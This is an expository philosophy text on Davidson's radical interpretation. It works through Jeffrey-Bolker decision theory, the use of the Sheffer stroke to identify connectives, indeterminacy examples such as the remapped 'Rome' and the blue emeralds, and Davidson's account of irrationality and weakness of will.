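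If prob(s and t) = 0 and prob(s or t) is not 0, then

des(s or t) = w × des(s) + (1 − w) × des(t), where w = prob(s) / [prob(s) + prob(t)].

In words, when two sentences cannot both be true, the desirability of "s or t" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose you have entered a raffle. For you, winning the bicycle has desirability 50 and probability 0.1, while winning the book has desirability 10 and probability 0.3. The weight w on the bicycle is 0.1 / 0.4, or 1/4, so the desirability of winning either is 1/4 × 50 + 3/4 × 10, which is 20. This is closer to 10 than to 50 because, if you win either prize, it is probably the book.

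Jeffrey also uses the axiom where Ramsey used bets. In Davidson's example, an agent considers betting one dollar and expects to win five if the next card is a club. The desirability of "The agent bets one dollar" is a weighted average over the two ways it could be true, with a club and without. If betting and winning has a desirability of 4, betting and losing has a desirability of −1, and the agent thinks a club will come up in a quarter of the cases in which the bet takes place, the average is 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × (−1), or 1/4. Unlike Ramsey, Jeffrey could allow the agent to care about clubs for their own sake.

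This averaging helps to answer Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's puzzle. If Kurt were picking the sentences he found more credible, he would rank "s or t" at least as high as either s or t, since it is at least as likely. If he is picking the sentences he wants to be true, and s and t are incompatible, he will rank "s or t" between them. An interpreter who confused the two attitudes would find that Kurt's choices did not fit the axiom.

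### Calculating a credence

The axiom gives a formula for credence when t is the negation of s. Exactly one of s and not-s is true, so their probabilities add up to 1, and the axiom becomes

des(s or not-s) = prob(s) × des(s) + (1 − prob(s)) × des(not-s).

The sentence "s or not-s" is a tautology, a sentence whose truth logic alone guarantees. Hearing that it will either rain or not rain is neither good nor bad news, so Davidson followed Jeffrey in giving every tautology a desirability of 0. The left-hand side is then 0, and we can solve for prob(s):

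prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s) / des(not-s)).

Let s be "Am Samstag regnet es". If des(s) = −3 and des(not-s) = 1, then prob(s) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 1/4. As a check, the weighted average is 1/4 × (−3) + 3/4 × 1 = 0. Rain on Saturday is three times as bad for Kurt as a dry day is good, so the two balance only if he thinks rain is a third as likely as a dry day.

The formula fails for a sentence that the agent does not care about, because the sentence and its negation then both have desirability 0. The interpreter can solve this by combining the sentence with one the agent does care about. Suppose Kurt does not mind whether the number of coins in a jar is even, but does want to be paid today. The interpreter can apply the formula to "The number is even and I am paid today" and to "The number is even and I am not paid today". If Kurt's credence in each is 1/4, his credence that the number is even is their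 sum, 1/2.

The interpreter observes only an ordering, in which Kurt prefers not-s to a tautology and a tautology to s. She has to construct the −3 and the 1 from many orderings of this kind, and she can start with comparisons that need no numbers. Suppose Kurt would be equally glad to hear that his aunt is coming to stay and that his brother is, but would be more disappointed to hear that his aunt is not coming than that his brother is not. Since he would welcome both visits equally, the difference in disappointment must come from his having a higher credence that his aunt will come.

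With enough sentences, the interpreter can also divide a welcome possibility into parts that are equally desirable and equally credible, then divide those parts again, which gives her a scale much as Ramsey's halving did. She then looks for credences and desirabilities that obey Jeffrey's axiom and reproduce the agent's whole ordering. The values −3, 1 and 1/4 would belong to one such assignment, though others with different credences can fit the same ordering. Davidson compared this with measuring length. We can give objects lengths only because we assume that if one is longer than a second, and the second longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If that failed even once, the whole theory of length would be false.

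### Finding the words for "not" and "or"

All of these formulas contain "not" or "or", and a radical interpreter does not yet know how the agent expresses either. Jeffrey did not have this problem, because he started from propositions, which already have meanings. Davidson noticed, however, that Jeffrey's method uses only truth-functional connectives. These are words such as "and", "or" and "not", which form a longer sentence whose truth depends only on the truth of its parts. If the interpreter could identify them, she could measure the agent's credences and desirabilities without knowing anything else about the language.

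She needs to find only one connective, "not both", which logicians write as a vertical stroke and call the Sheffer stroke. The others can then be built from it:

- "not s" is s | s
- "s and t" is (s | t) | (s | t)
- "s or t" is (s | s) | (t | t)

Suppose the agent often joins sentences with the invented word "dak", and the interpreter wonders whether it means "not both". If it does, then "t dak t" means "not t", and "t dak (t dak t)" means "not both t and not-t", which is a tautology. By Jeffrey's axiom, a sentence and its negation cannot both be better than a tautology or both be worse, because their average is equal to it. So the interpreter checks whether two conditions hold for all sentences s and t:

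- If the agent prefers s to "t dak (t dak t)", then the agent does not also prefer "s dak s" to it.
- If the agent prefers "t dak (t dak t)" to s, then the agent does not also prefer it to "s dak s".

The interpreter must also find at least two sentences for which "s dak s" and "t dak t" differ in desirability. Otherwise "dak" might be a connective that always produces a truth, which would satisfy the other two conditions trivially. Davidson held that "not both" is the only truth-functional connective that meets all the conditions.

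Davidson arrived at this after several attempts, which Rabinowicz traces. When he first published the theory in 1980, he looked for "neither ... nor" instead. He relied on the principle that anyone who prefers s to t also prefers not-t to not-s, which is false in general. For example, a small unexpected gift may be better news than the arrival of a salary you were almost sure of, yet you would much rather go without the gift than without the salary. The test also could not distinguish "neither ... nor" from "not both", since joining a sentence to itself with either one produces the sentence's negation.

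In a 1979 lecture in Oslo, Davidson tried "either s or t, but not both", assuming that its desirability must lie between those of s and t. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him that it need not. Rabinowicz gives an example with three equally likely outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, with desirabilities of 0, 2 and 3. Let s be "the first or the second" and t be "the first or the third". Their desirabilities are 1 and 1.5. "Either s or t, but not both" rules out the first outcome and leaves the other two, so its desirability is 2.5, higher than both.

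Rabinowicz finds gaps in the final version too. If "dak" means "neither ... nor", then "t dak (t dak t)" is a contradiction. Jeffrey's theory assigns no desirability to contradictions, so the agent never ranks this sentence against another. The two conditions therefore hold vacuously. The interpreter can close this gap by checking that the agent ranks the sentence. She also has to consider connectives that are not truth-functional, such as "it is impossible that both", which might pass the test.

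The test is circular because it assumes that the agent's preferences obey Jeffrey's rules, and the interpreter cannot check this until she has identified the connectives used to state the rules. Rabinowicz thinks she can escape the circle by trial and error. She supposes that "dak" means "not both", works out what the agent's other preferences should then be, and tries another word if they do not fit. This seems right, and it is how she proceeds everywhere else. He also points out that the connectives would be easy to identify if Davidson allowed her to know which sentences the agent holds true and which false. Holding true depends no more on prior interpretation than preferring true does, so Davidson may have excluded it only because a theory with a single kind of evidence is more elegant.

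### From numbers to meanings

At this stage the interpreter may know that Kurt gives "Am Samstag regnet es" a credence of 1/4 and a desirability of −3 without knowing that the sentence is about rain. She can recognise "not", "and" and "or", but has not yet interpreted any complete sentence. She then interprets his sentences much as in Davidson's earlier method, but uses credences instead of simple acceptance.

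She looks first for more logical structure. Patterns in what Kurt accepts and rejects help her find his words for "all" and "some", and so see how his sentences divide into names and predicates. The word for identity should be easy to find, because if Kurt accepts a sentence of the form "a is b" and accepts that a has some property, he will accept that b has it too. Davidson set aside the exceptions, which include sentences about what someone believes, such as those about Galileo and the Earth.

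Next she looks at what causes Kurt's preferences, and uses this to work out what causes his credences. She interprets "Es regnet" much as before, using charity, except that she now tracks how his credence in it rises and falls with the rain. Words such as "this" and "now" are especially useful because they tie a predicate to an object or event she can see.

The interpreter leaves words for things that nobody can simply observe until last, and interprets them using conditional probabilities. These measure how likely Kurt would think one sentence if he supposed another to be true. She calculates them by dividing his credence that both sentences are true by his credence in the one he supposes. Suppose his credence is 0.3 that someone in his house has an infection, 0.2 that someone has a fever, and 0.18 that both are true. His credence in an infection given a fever is then 0.18 / 0.2, or 0.9.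 He treats fever as strong evidence of infection, which helps her recognise his word for infection even though neither of them can see one. Conditional probabilities may also explain why he sometimes misapplies an ordinary word when he cannot see well.

Once the interpreter knows what a sentence means, she also knows what Kurt believes and wants. The credence of 1/4 becomes a fairly low degree of belief that it will rain on Saturday, and the −3 becomes a wish that it won't.

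### What the representation theorem assumes

Davidson relied on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker to guarantee that suitable credences and desirabilities exist. The theorem requires that the agent can compare any two sentences and that the comparisons form a consistent ranking. Logically equivalent sentences must rank equally, however long and complicated they are. If two sentences s and t are incompatible, "s or t" must rank strictly between them, or level with both if they are equally desirable. The ranking must also have no sudden jumps when a series of sentences approaches a limit.

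In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker explains that averaging and continuity are not enough, and adds a condition called impartiality. Suppose sentences s and t are incompatible and equally desirable, and a third sentence u is incompatible with both and either more or less desirable than they are. If the agent is indifferent between "s or u" and "t or u", then s and t must be equally credible, because they move the average by the same amount. Impartiality requires that the agent then be indifferent between "s or u" and "t or u" for any other such u.

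The theorem also places two conditions on the range of sentences. For every sentence that could be true, there must be a more specific one that could also be true, as "It is raining and the bus is late" is more specific than "It is raining". And for any collection of sentences, even an infinite one, there must be a sentence equivalent to "At least one of these is true". Rabinowicz points out that no ordinary language can meet both conditions. One way to see this is to take an infinite list of sentences, no two of which can be true together. Each selection of sentences from the list needs its own sentence equivalent to "At least one of these is true". The sentences of a language can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many selections to number this way, so some selections must lack such a sentence.

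Rabinowicz concludes that Davidson's move from propositions to sentences makes Bolker's method unusable. He considers the reply that an interpreter needs only approximate credences, so a rich but limited stock of sentences might be enough. This is a reasonable hope, since we can measure a table without a ruler that has infinitely many marks. But someone would have to prove that a suitable version of Bolker's theorem holds for such a stock, and Davidson did not discuss the problem. Until there is such a proof, the theorem supports Davidson's scheme only by analogy.

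Even if such a theorem applied, it would show only that we can describe an agent as having certain credences and desirabilities, not that the agent has them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson cite Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg for this objection. They reply that the gap closes for someone who takes decision theory to be an account of what beliefs and desires are. David Lewis, who had his own theory of radical interpretation, called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". Davidson can give this reply too, but then he cannot use the theorem as an independent argument for interpretationism, because he has to assume something close to interpretationism before he can draw any conclusion from the theorem about what Kurt really believes.

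### Criticism from Dresner, and Davidson's own doubts

We describe a belief by naming the proposition believed and by giving a number for how strongly someone believes it. Dresner (2014), in *Decision theory, propositional measurement, and unified interpretation*, asks how these two descriptions are related and considers Davidson's theory a failed attempt to answer. The theory is vulnerable because Davidson's interpreter reaches the two descriptions by different methods. She gets the numbers from a ranking of sentences she does not understand, then gets the contents from charity and the causes of the agent's attitudes. The theorem covers only the first step. Dresner proposes instead to treat meaning, action and the content of attitudes together within a theory of measurement.

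That proposal draws on the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, who kept acts, states of the world and consequences separate. His theory creates other difficulties for a radical interpreter. Savage assumed that for every consequence there is an act that would produce it whatever the state of the world. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that many such acts are impossible. For example, no act could have the same consequence whether a meteorite soon killed everyone or humanity lasted another 200,000 years. They add that the theorist draws up the list of acts and states, and the agent may not think of them in the same way.

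Dresner (2015) later argued in *Davidson's Interpretations* that Davidson brought desire and preference into radical interpretation but left out actions other than speech. This is a fair complaint about the evidence he chose. Davidson wanted to explain what people do as well as what they say, yet his interpreter begins with Kurt's preferences between sentences, and her data don't include whether he takes an umbrella to work. She could use that later as a check. If she had concluded that Kurt gave rain a high credence and badly wanted to stay dry, but he regularly left his umbrella at home, she would have reason to reconsider her interpretation.

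Davidson knew that his scheme was incomplete. At the end of the essay he called his account of the norms of interpretation "at crucial points crude, vague, or too rigid". He had required a speaker's beliefs to be consistent "up to a point at least", without saying where that point lies. In *What Thought Requires* he said that the theory is formally as clear and precise as any science, and that the difficulty lies in applying it. People do not agree on the standards of rationality outside logic and decision theory, and an interpreter has to use her own standards even when comparing them with a speaker's.

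## How different interpretations can fit the same behaviour equally well

Suppose the interpreter has a truth theory for Kurt's German and a credence and a desirability for each of his sentences, and nothing she has observed counts against any of it. A colleague who has watched Kurt just as closely may have a different theory that fits just as well. The two might disagree about what Kurt's words refer to, or about whether a strange remark shows a strange belief or a strange use of a word. They might also disagree about how likely he thinks something is and how much he wants it, or about whether it is worse to credit him with a false belief or with a bad inference. These disagreements have different causes, and some are easier to settle than others.

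### Moving Rome a hundred miles south

Davidson gives an example of the disagreement about reference in *Indeterminism and Antirealism* (1997). An ordinary truth theory for English says that "Rome" refers to Rome and that "is a city in Italy" applies to cities in Italy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets these axioms beside an unusual pair:

- "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome.
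- "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy.

On the unusual theory, "Rome is a city in Italy" is true if and only if an Italian city lies 100 miles north of the area that the theory assigns to "Rome". The place 100 miles north of that area is Rome itself, so in any circumstances we could describe, the sentence is true exactly when Rome is a city in Italy. Davidson's requirement that truth conditions hold like laws ruled out the theory that connected snow with green grass, but it does not rule out this one.

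The same reinterpretation works for every sentence and for any one-to-one remapping in which every object is the destination of some object. One-to-one means that no two objects go to the same object. (A shift to the south fails near the South Pole, but turning the whole globe by one degree of longitude works.) Let f(x) be the object to which the remapping takes x. A name that referred to x now refers to f(x), a predicate that applied to x now applies to f(x), and a relational expression that applied to x and y now applies to f(x) and f(y).

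To prove that sentences keep their truth values, we can show that a phrase with gaps, such as "__ is north of __", applies to f(x) and f(y) on the new theory if and only if it applied to x and y on the old one.

1. For simple phrases, this follows from how we changed the theory. No other objects go to f(x) and f(y), so the phrase cannot have come to apply to them for any other reason. Filling a gap with a name changes nothing, because the name has moved along with its object.
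2. Whether a phrase built with "not", "and" or "or" applies to some objects depends only on whether its parts do. If the claim holds for the parts, it therefore holds for the whole.
3. On the old theory, "Something is north of __" applied to y if "__ is north of __" applied to some x and y. In that case the latter phrase now applies to f(x) and f(y), so "Something is north of __" applies to f(y). The reverse also holds, because every object is f(x) for some x. "Everything" needs no separate treatment, since "Everything is F" means that it is not the case that something is not F.

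A complete sentence is a phrase with no gaps left, so it is true on the new theory if and only if it was true on the old one. The new theory also preserves entailments between sentences. The proof does not depend on the distance, and *The Price of Inscrutability* discusses a version in which no fact settles whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney.

Kurt's actions also fit the unusual theory. Suppose he says that he wants to be in Rome and then boards a train to Rome. The theory takes "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, which is a stretch of the Tyrrhenian Sea, and he does not seem to be heading there. But the theory also reinterprets "is in". If the remapping shifts places but not people, "Kurt is in Rome" is now true when Kurt is 100 miles north of that stretch of sea. Under the unusual theory, then, he wants to be 100 miles north of it, and the train will take him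 there.

According to Davidson, this happens because an interpreter's evidence concerns whole sentences, since only sentences have a use in communication. She can find out when Kurt accepts "This is Rome", but she has no separate evidence about the word "Rome". She must still keep to one theory, because mixing them produces errors. If she reinterpreted the predicate but not the names, "Milan is a city in Italy" would be true only if Milan lay 100 miles south of an Italian city. The sentence would then be false, because the land 100 miles north of Milan is in Switzerland.

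In *Permutations and Foster Problems*, Williams doubts that this argument works within Davidson's theory of meaning. He argues that the principle it needs also revives John Foster's objection from the 1970s. The two may be connected because, if any theory with equivalent truth conditions is as good as the ordinary one, then so is the theory that adds "and 2 + 2 = 4" to the truth condition of "Schnee ist weiss". An interpreter could object that nothing Kurt does suggests a thought about arithmetic, but the same objection applies to a thought about the Tyrrhenian Sea.

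Davidson could reply that the two cases differ. Someone who believes that snow is white and that 2 + 2 = 4 should be ready to infer the second part from the whole, but Kurt does not treat "Schnee ist weiss" as a reason to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. The unusual theory of "Rome", by contrast, preserves all his inferences. This reply is fair, but it assumes that only the pattern of inferences matters. A philosopher who thinks that words refer to more natural things where they can will say that the ordinary theory is better.

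### Blue emeralds

Remapping never turns a true sentence into a false one, but two good interpretations can also disagree about whether a speaker is right. Davidson found that he often disagreed with other people about whether something was green or blue, and that he did so consistently over a fairly definite range of cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts this into a case about emeralds. Suppose that Vera calls every emerald she sees "blue". We could interpret her in two ways:

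| Interpretation | What Vera means by "blue" | What she believes about emeralds | "That emerald is blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word | green | They are green. | true |
| Unusual belief | blue | They are blue. | false |

Further observation can rule out crude versions of both interpretations. If Vera calls grass "green", then her word "blue" cannot mean green in general, though it might cover blue and the bluish greens. If she matches emeralds with the same paint samples as everyone else, her eyesight is not at fault, but she might still be wrong about which side of the border between blue and green this shade falls on. When your friend misnamed the yawl, you could ask him where the small mast stood. You could not ask Vera a similar question, because she does not recognise blue by any other feature she could describe.

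Each interpretation makes Vera wrong about something. If she uses "blue" in an unusual sense, her beliefs about emeralds are true, but she is wrong to think that everyone else uses the word as she does. If she uses it in the usual sense, she is wrong about the colour of emeralds. Davidson's rule about openly observable matters favours the first interpretation, since the emeralds are in plain view. Tyler Burge's point about arthritis favours the second, at least if Vera means to speak as her community does. Davidson thought that there may be no way to decide, because an interpreter can keep either interpretation by adjusting what else Vera is taken to mean and believe.

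Davidson followed Quine in rejecting any sharp line between sentences that are true purely because of what their words mean and all other sentences. If there were such a line, anyone who rejected a sentence of the first kind would be using one of its words in an unusual way, which would make it easier to tell unusual meanings from unusual beliefs. More generally, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence tests a whole theory at once, so an interpreter can change her interpretation of one sentence if she makes complementary changes to others.

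The size of those changes varies from word to word. Few of Vera's other beliefs depend on where blue ends and green begins, so moving that border requires only small changes. If we took "rain" to mean snow, we would have to reinterpret what she says about umbrellas, puddles, temperature and the seasons, and would soon find her unintelligible. The emerald case is a good argument that the meanings of ordinary words are indeterminate at the edges, but it does not show that Vera might mean just anything.

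### Trading credence against desirability

Kurt's credence that it will rain on Saturday was calculated as 1/4 from desirabilities of −3 for rain and 1 for a dry day. With desirabilities of −7.5 and 0.833, the same formula would give 1/10. We could not tell from any of Kurt's preferences between sentences which pair of desirabilities is right.

A slightly larger example makes it clear why. Suppose Kurt is certain that exactly one of four people will call on him on Saturday. One interpreter thinks he is calm about this, and another thinks he is anxious:

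| Visitor | Calm: credence | Calm: desirability | Anxious: credence | Anxious: desirability | Product on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 0.25 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.875 | 0.75 |
| Friend | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.833 | 0.25 |
| Neighbour | 0.25 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Landlord | 0.25 | −3 | 0.1 | −7.5 | −0.75 |

The calm Kurt thinks that his sister and his landlord are equally likely to call. The anxious Kurt thinks that his sister is four times as likely to call as his landlord, but his dread of the landlord is four times as strong as his pleasure at seeing his sister. To get the anxious Kurt's values, we multiply each of the calm Kurt's credences by 1 + 0.2 × the calm Kurt's desirability, and divide that desirability by the same number. For the sister this number is 1.6, so her credence rises from 0.25 to 0.4 and her desirability falls from 3 to 1.875.

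Both interpretations rank the single visitors in the same order. A short proof shows that they also agree about every combination, such as "My sister or my landlord will call".

Let P be the calm credence in a combination, which is the sum of the credences of its outcomes. Let V be the sum of those outcomes' products in the last column. By Jeffrey's averaging axiom, the calm desirability of the combination is U = V / P.

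The anxious interpretation has the same V, because we multiplied one factor of each product and divided the other by the same number. Its credence in the combination is P + 0.2V. The anxious desirability is therefore

U′ = V / (P + 0.2V) = U / (1 + 0.2U).

Now take two combinations with calm desirabilities U₁ and U₂. The difference between their anxious desirabilities is

U₁′ − U₂′ = (U₁ − U₂) / [(1 + 0.2U₁)(1 + 0.2U₂)].

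No combination has a calm desirability below −3, so each bracket in the denominator is at least 0.4. The difference therefore has the same sign as U₁ − U₂ and is zero when U₁ and U₂ are equal, so the two interpretations agree on every preference and every tie. For example, "My sister or my neighbour will call" and "My friend will call" are equally desirable on both interpretations. Each has a desirability of 1 if Kurt is calm and 0.833 if he is anxious.

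### The general rule and its limits

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the general rule. It comes from a theorem about uniqueness that Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restated for Jeffrey's theory. In Davidson's notation, the new credences and desirabilities are

prob′(s) = prob(s) × (c × des(s) + d)

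des′(s) = (a × des(s) + b) / (c × des(s) + d).

The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is greater than 0, so that better sentences stay better.
- c × des(s) + d equals 1 when s is a tautology, so that certainty keeps a probability of 1.
- c × des(s) + d is greater than 0 for every sentence that could be true, so that no credence falls to zero or below.

In the example, a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.2 and d = 1. If the agent's preferences satisfy Bolker's conditions, a transformation of this kind relates any two sets of credences and desirabilities that fit those preferences. When c is 0, the credences stay the same, and only the unit and zero point of desirability change.

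The interpreter can still learn a good deal. If we keep the desirability of a tautology at 0, and no possibility has a desirability above 3 or below −3, then c must lie between −1/3 and 1/3. Kurt's credence that his sister will call can then be anything between 0 and 1/2. His credence in anything that is neither good nor bad news for him stays the same. For example, "My sister or my landlord will call" has a desirability of 0, and his credence in it is 1/2 on both interpretations.

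The range for c narrows as the best possibilities get better and the worst get worse. If Kurt's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c must be 0, and the credences are unique. This is because a positive c would give a negative credence to any sentence with a desirability below −1/c, and a negative c would do the same to any sentence with a desirability above −1/c.

But the interpreter can hardly count on a person's desirabilities being unlimited in both directions. They can't be if the person has a best or a worst prospect, and Broome points out that lacking both is not enough. He finds no intuitive account of what else the person's preferences would have to be like.

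Ramsey's method removes the freedom in another way, by using bets. Suppose Kurt could let the toss of a fair coin decide whether his sister or his landlord calls. If he is calm, the toss is worth 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × (−3), or 0, and he will not mind whether it happens. If he is anxious, it is worth 1/2 × 1.875 + 1/2 × (−7.5), or about −2.8, and he will want to avoid it. Jeffrey's theory does not include such preferences, because forming them may require an agent to imagine impossible causes, such as a coin toss that decides whether tomorrow will be fine.

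An interpreter could also use direct evidence about belief. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, starts from an agent's rankings of various things by likelihood and by preference, each made under various suppositions. He proves that suitable rankings fix a unique set of probabilities, and fix desirabilities except for the choice of unit and zero. In Kurt's case, a single comparison would be enough to choose between the two interpretations in the table, because the one on which he is calm is wrong if he thinks his sister is more likely to call than his landlord.

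A radical interpreter could presumably observe which of two sentences Kurt is more confident of without understanding either, just as she can observe which sentences he holds true. Her freedom to offset a change in the credences she assigns him with a change in the desirabilities therefore seems to come from Davidson's decision to start from preferences alone. We could learn something about Kurt's mind from this freedom only if Davidson had a reason to exclude the other evidence.

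Davidson described this freedom differently at different times. In 1980 he reported that Jeffrey's theory determines credences and desirabilities less tightly than Ramsey's does. He welcomed this because it seemed to him to match the way an interpreter can assign different meanings to a speaker's words by attributing different beliefs to the speaker. In a 1995 essay on whether there could be a science of rationality, he wrote that his theory measures credences on a ratio scale, as we measure length, and desirabilities on an interval scale, as we measure temperature. On that account, Kurt's credence in a visit from his sister would be fixed once we assigned 1 to certainty. He added in a footnote that this strictly applies to Ramsey's theory and that Jeffrey's differs marginally. But the difference between the calm and the anxious Kurt is more than marginal, and Davidson built his theory on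 Jeffrey's, so his 1980 statement is more accurate.

### When the value of money depends on the state of the world

Leonard Savage's decision theory faces a parallel problem when the value someone places on a consequence depends on the state of the world. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Health insurance is a standard example, because money may be worth more or less to someone when they are ill.

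Suppose Kurt is choosing between insurance policies. Each pays him x euros if he falls ill and y euros if he stays well. We can explain his choices by supposing that his credence in falling ill is 0.2 and that a euro is worth 1 to him in either case. A policy is then worth 0.2x + 0.8y. But we could also suppose that his credence in falling ill is 0.5, and that a euro is worth 0.4 to him when he is ill and 1.6 when he is well. The value of a policy is then 0.5 × 0.4x + 0.5 × 1.6y, which is again 0.2x + 0.8y. We therefore can't tell from any choice between policies whether Kurt expects to stay healthy or values money less when he is ill.

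Savage avoided this by assuming that a consequence has the same value in every state. This assumption selects the first explanation, although Kurt's choices fit the second equally well. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) gives axioms within Savage's framework for preferences that depend on events, but the resulting probabilities are not unique.

If value can depend on the state in any way at all, Savage's framework allows more freedom than Jeffrey's theory, where a single number c governs all the changes in credence. We can multiply the credence in each state by a different positive number, as long as the credences still add up to 1, and divide the values in that state by the same number without changing the person's preferences. This is also a practical problem, because if a treatment should depend on how likely the doctor thinks each result is and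 how much the patient wants it, someone has to be able to separate credences from desires.

### When truth and coherence compete

Even if the interpreter had perfect evidence about credences, she would still have to decide which faults matter most. Suppose a villager calls people "maku" when they have a fever. He says that Anna is maku and concludes that somebody must have wished her harm.

The interpreter could take "maku" to mean "feverish". This reading does better by correspondence, because Anna's forehead is hot and the villager is right about her. But it makes his conclusion baffling, because a fever is no reason to suspect anyone of ill will. The interpreter could instead take the word to mean "under a curse". The villager is then wrong about Anna, but this reading does better by coherence, because a curse requires someone to make it and his conclusion therefore makes sense.

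The following scores out of 10 are invented, and only show how the choice depends on the weights:

| Reading of "maku" | Truth | Coherence | Equal weights | Truth counts double | Coherence counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feverish | 9 | 5 | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| under a curse | 6 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 22 |

The readings tie when the weights are equal. If truth counts double, "feverish" wins by three points, and if coherence does, "under a curse" wins by three. Davidson's three general rules do not include such weights.

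It can easily happen that neither of two readings is better on every reasonable weighting of truth and coherence, even though exact ties may be very rare. If there were a single exact weighting, the readings here would tie only if truth and coherence counted equally, and a little more evidence would favour one or the other. But suppose that any weighting from 40 per cent for truth and 60 per cent for coherence to the reverse is reasonable. "Under a curse" then wins at one end of the range and "feverish" at the other. If we learned something that raised the coherence of "feverish" from 5 to 5.5, each reading would still win at one end, so the two were not exactly equal before.

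The trade-off between truth and coherence seems to be the most stubborn source of rival interpretations. More evidence about what the villager says and does will change how each interpretation scores, and in many cases one will score higher on both. When none does, the interpreter needs a better account of rationality to decide how to weigh truth against coherence, because further observation of the villager cannot settle that.

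### From rival interpretations to indeterminacy

So far these cases show only underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which interpretation is true. Davidson also believed in indeterminacy, on which no fact, known or unknown, settles it. His argument needs four premises:

1. The evidence available to a radical interpreter, together with the norms of interpretation, determines all the facts about what a speaker means, believes and wants.
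2. For some speakers, at least two interpretations fit all this evidence and satisfy the norms equally well, or at least neither does better than the other.
3. These interpretations differ in what they say the speaker means, believes or wants.
4. If the evidence and norms determine all the facts, and do not favour either of two differing interpretations, then no fact makes one of them right and the other wrong.

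It follows that, for some speakers, it is indeterminate what they mean, believe or want.

The first premise, that the radical interpreter's evidence exhausts the facts, turns underdetermination into indeterminacy. Gross (2012) calls it "exhaustion" in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*. Davidson based it on his view that meaning is essentially public. Gross reports that Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig could not reconstruct a persuasive argument for the premise from Davidson's writings. They allow that there may be no decisive argument on matters so fundamental, and that we may have to judge each view by how well it fits everything else we believe. Someone who rejects exhaustion can accept every example in this section and still hold that there is a fact about whether Vera has a false belief about emeralds.

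The second premise needs only one convincing case. The emeralds and the villager support it better than the calm and anxious Kurt, since a single comparison of likelihood would decide between the two interpretations of Kurt. The remapping of Rome satisfies the second premise if the only evidence is at the level of sentences, but Davidson would question whether it satisfies the third. He thought the two theories of "Rome" represent the same thoughts in different ways, as pounds and kilograms represent the same weight.

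Rawling, who wrote his dissertation under Davidson, thinks that rival interpretations can differ more deeply than that. One interpreter may take a hand movement as a signal and explain it by a set of beliefs and intentions, while another may take it as a mere scratch and explain it without any. The two interpreters then attribute different numbers of beliefs, so they cannot be attributing the same beliefs under different names.

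Rawling draws a more drastic conclusion than indeterminacy. He thinks that if there is no more to beliefs than radical interpretation can reveal, and it does not reveal a unique set of them, then there are no beliefs at all. This would undermine Davidson's account, because the principle of charity requires speakers to have beliefs, most of them true.

The conclusion does not follow from those two premises alone. Interpretations that differ on some points can agree on others. On both the calm and the anxious interpretation, Kurt prefers a visit from his sister to one from his landlord and is certain that somebody will call. If every acceptable interpretation of Kurt credits him with a belief, their disagreement on other points gives us no reason to deny that he has it. Rawling would need to show that acceptable interpretations credit him with no beliefs in common, and a hand movement that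 might be a signal or a scratch does not show that.

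## Interpreting agents who are not fully rational

Davidson's method requires an interpreter to find people largely rational, yet people often act against their own judgement, believe what comforts them, and make conflicting choices. An interpreter can explain away almost any such failure by changing the attitudes she assigns. If Kurt resolves to stay at home and then goes out, she can say that he wanted to go out more than he admitted. She would never find anyone irrational if she always did this, but if she took every apparent failure at face value, she would soon have no idea what Kurt believed or wanted.

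Davidson treated irrationality as a conflict among a person's own attitudes and standards, so not every mistake is irrational, and no single belief can be irrational by itself. In *Incoherence and Irrationality*, he describes coming home one afternoon to find a neighbour's wife in the house. She offered him a drink, which he thought kind of her, and he supposed that his wife had rearranged the furniture. He realised that he had walked into the house next door only when he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his own. His belief that he was at home was false but understandable. By his own account, he was irrational only in that he normally looks for another hypothesis when his explanations become strange, and this time he was slow to do so.

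### A cause that is not a reason

Davidson's main example in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) comes from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that it won't hurt anyone. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may stick out of the hedge and be just as dangerous there, so he goes back and returns it to the path. Each action is reasonable given what he believes and wants. But if he thinks the danger too slight to justify the trouble, judges that all things considered he should stay on the tram, and goes back anyway, he shows what philosophers call weakness of will.

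Socrates held that nobody knowingly does what is worse, so on his view the man on the tram must be ignorant of something. On another view, a passion overpowers the will, as when Medea begs her hand not to murder her children, but then the man would not be acting intentionally. Aristotle suggested that such people lose touch with part of what they know. Davidson accepted that some cases are like Medea's or Aristotle's. But the man on the tram knows what he is doing, does it on purpose, and thinks it is a mistake.

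In Davidson's explanation, the man's wish to move the branch is one of his reasons for going back, although he thinks other reasons outweigh it. The wish also makes him ignore his own principle that one should do what one judges best all things considered. It gives him a motive for ignoring this principle but is no argument against it, so the wish has an effect for which it is not a reason. Wishful thinking is a simpler case. A young man who would like to have shapely calves may come to believe that he has them, though his wish is no evidence that he does.

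We normally explain attitudes by citing other attitudes that make them reasonable, so it is unclear how we could explain irrational ones. Davidson noticed that one person's attitudes often affect another person's without being reasons for them. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to enter my garden, my wish causes you to come in, but it is not your reason for coming. He proposed that something similar happens within a single mind, which has partly independent divisions, each with its own fairly coherent beliefs and desires. An attitude in one division can affect attitudes in another without being a reason for them. The divisions overlap, and Davidson did not think of them as little agents.

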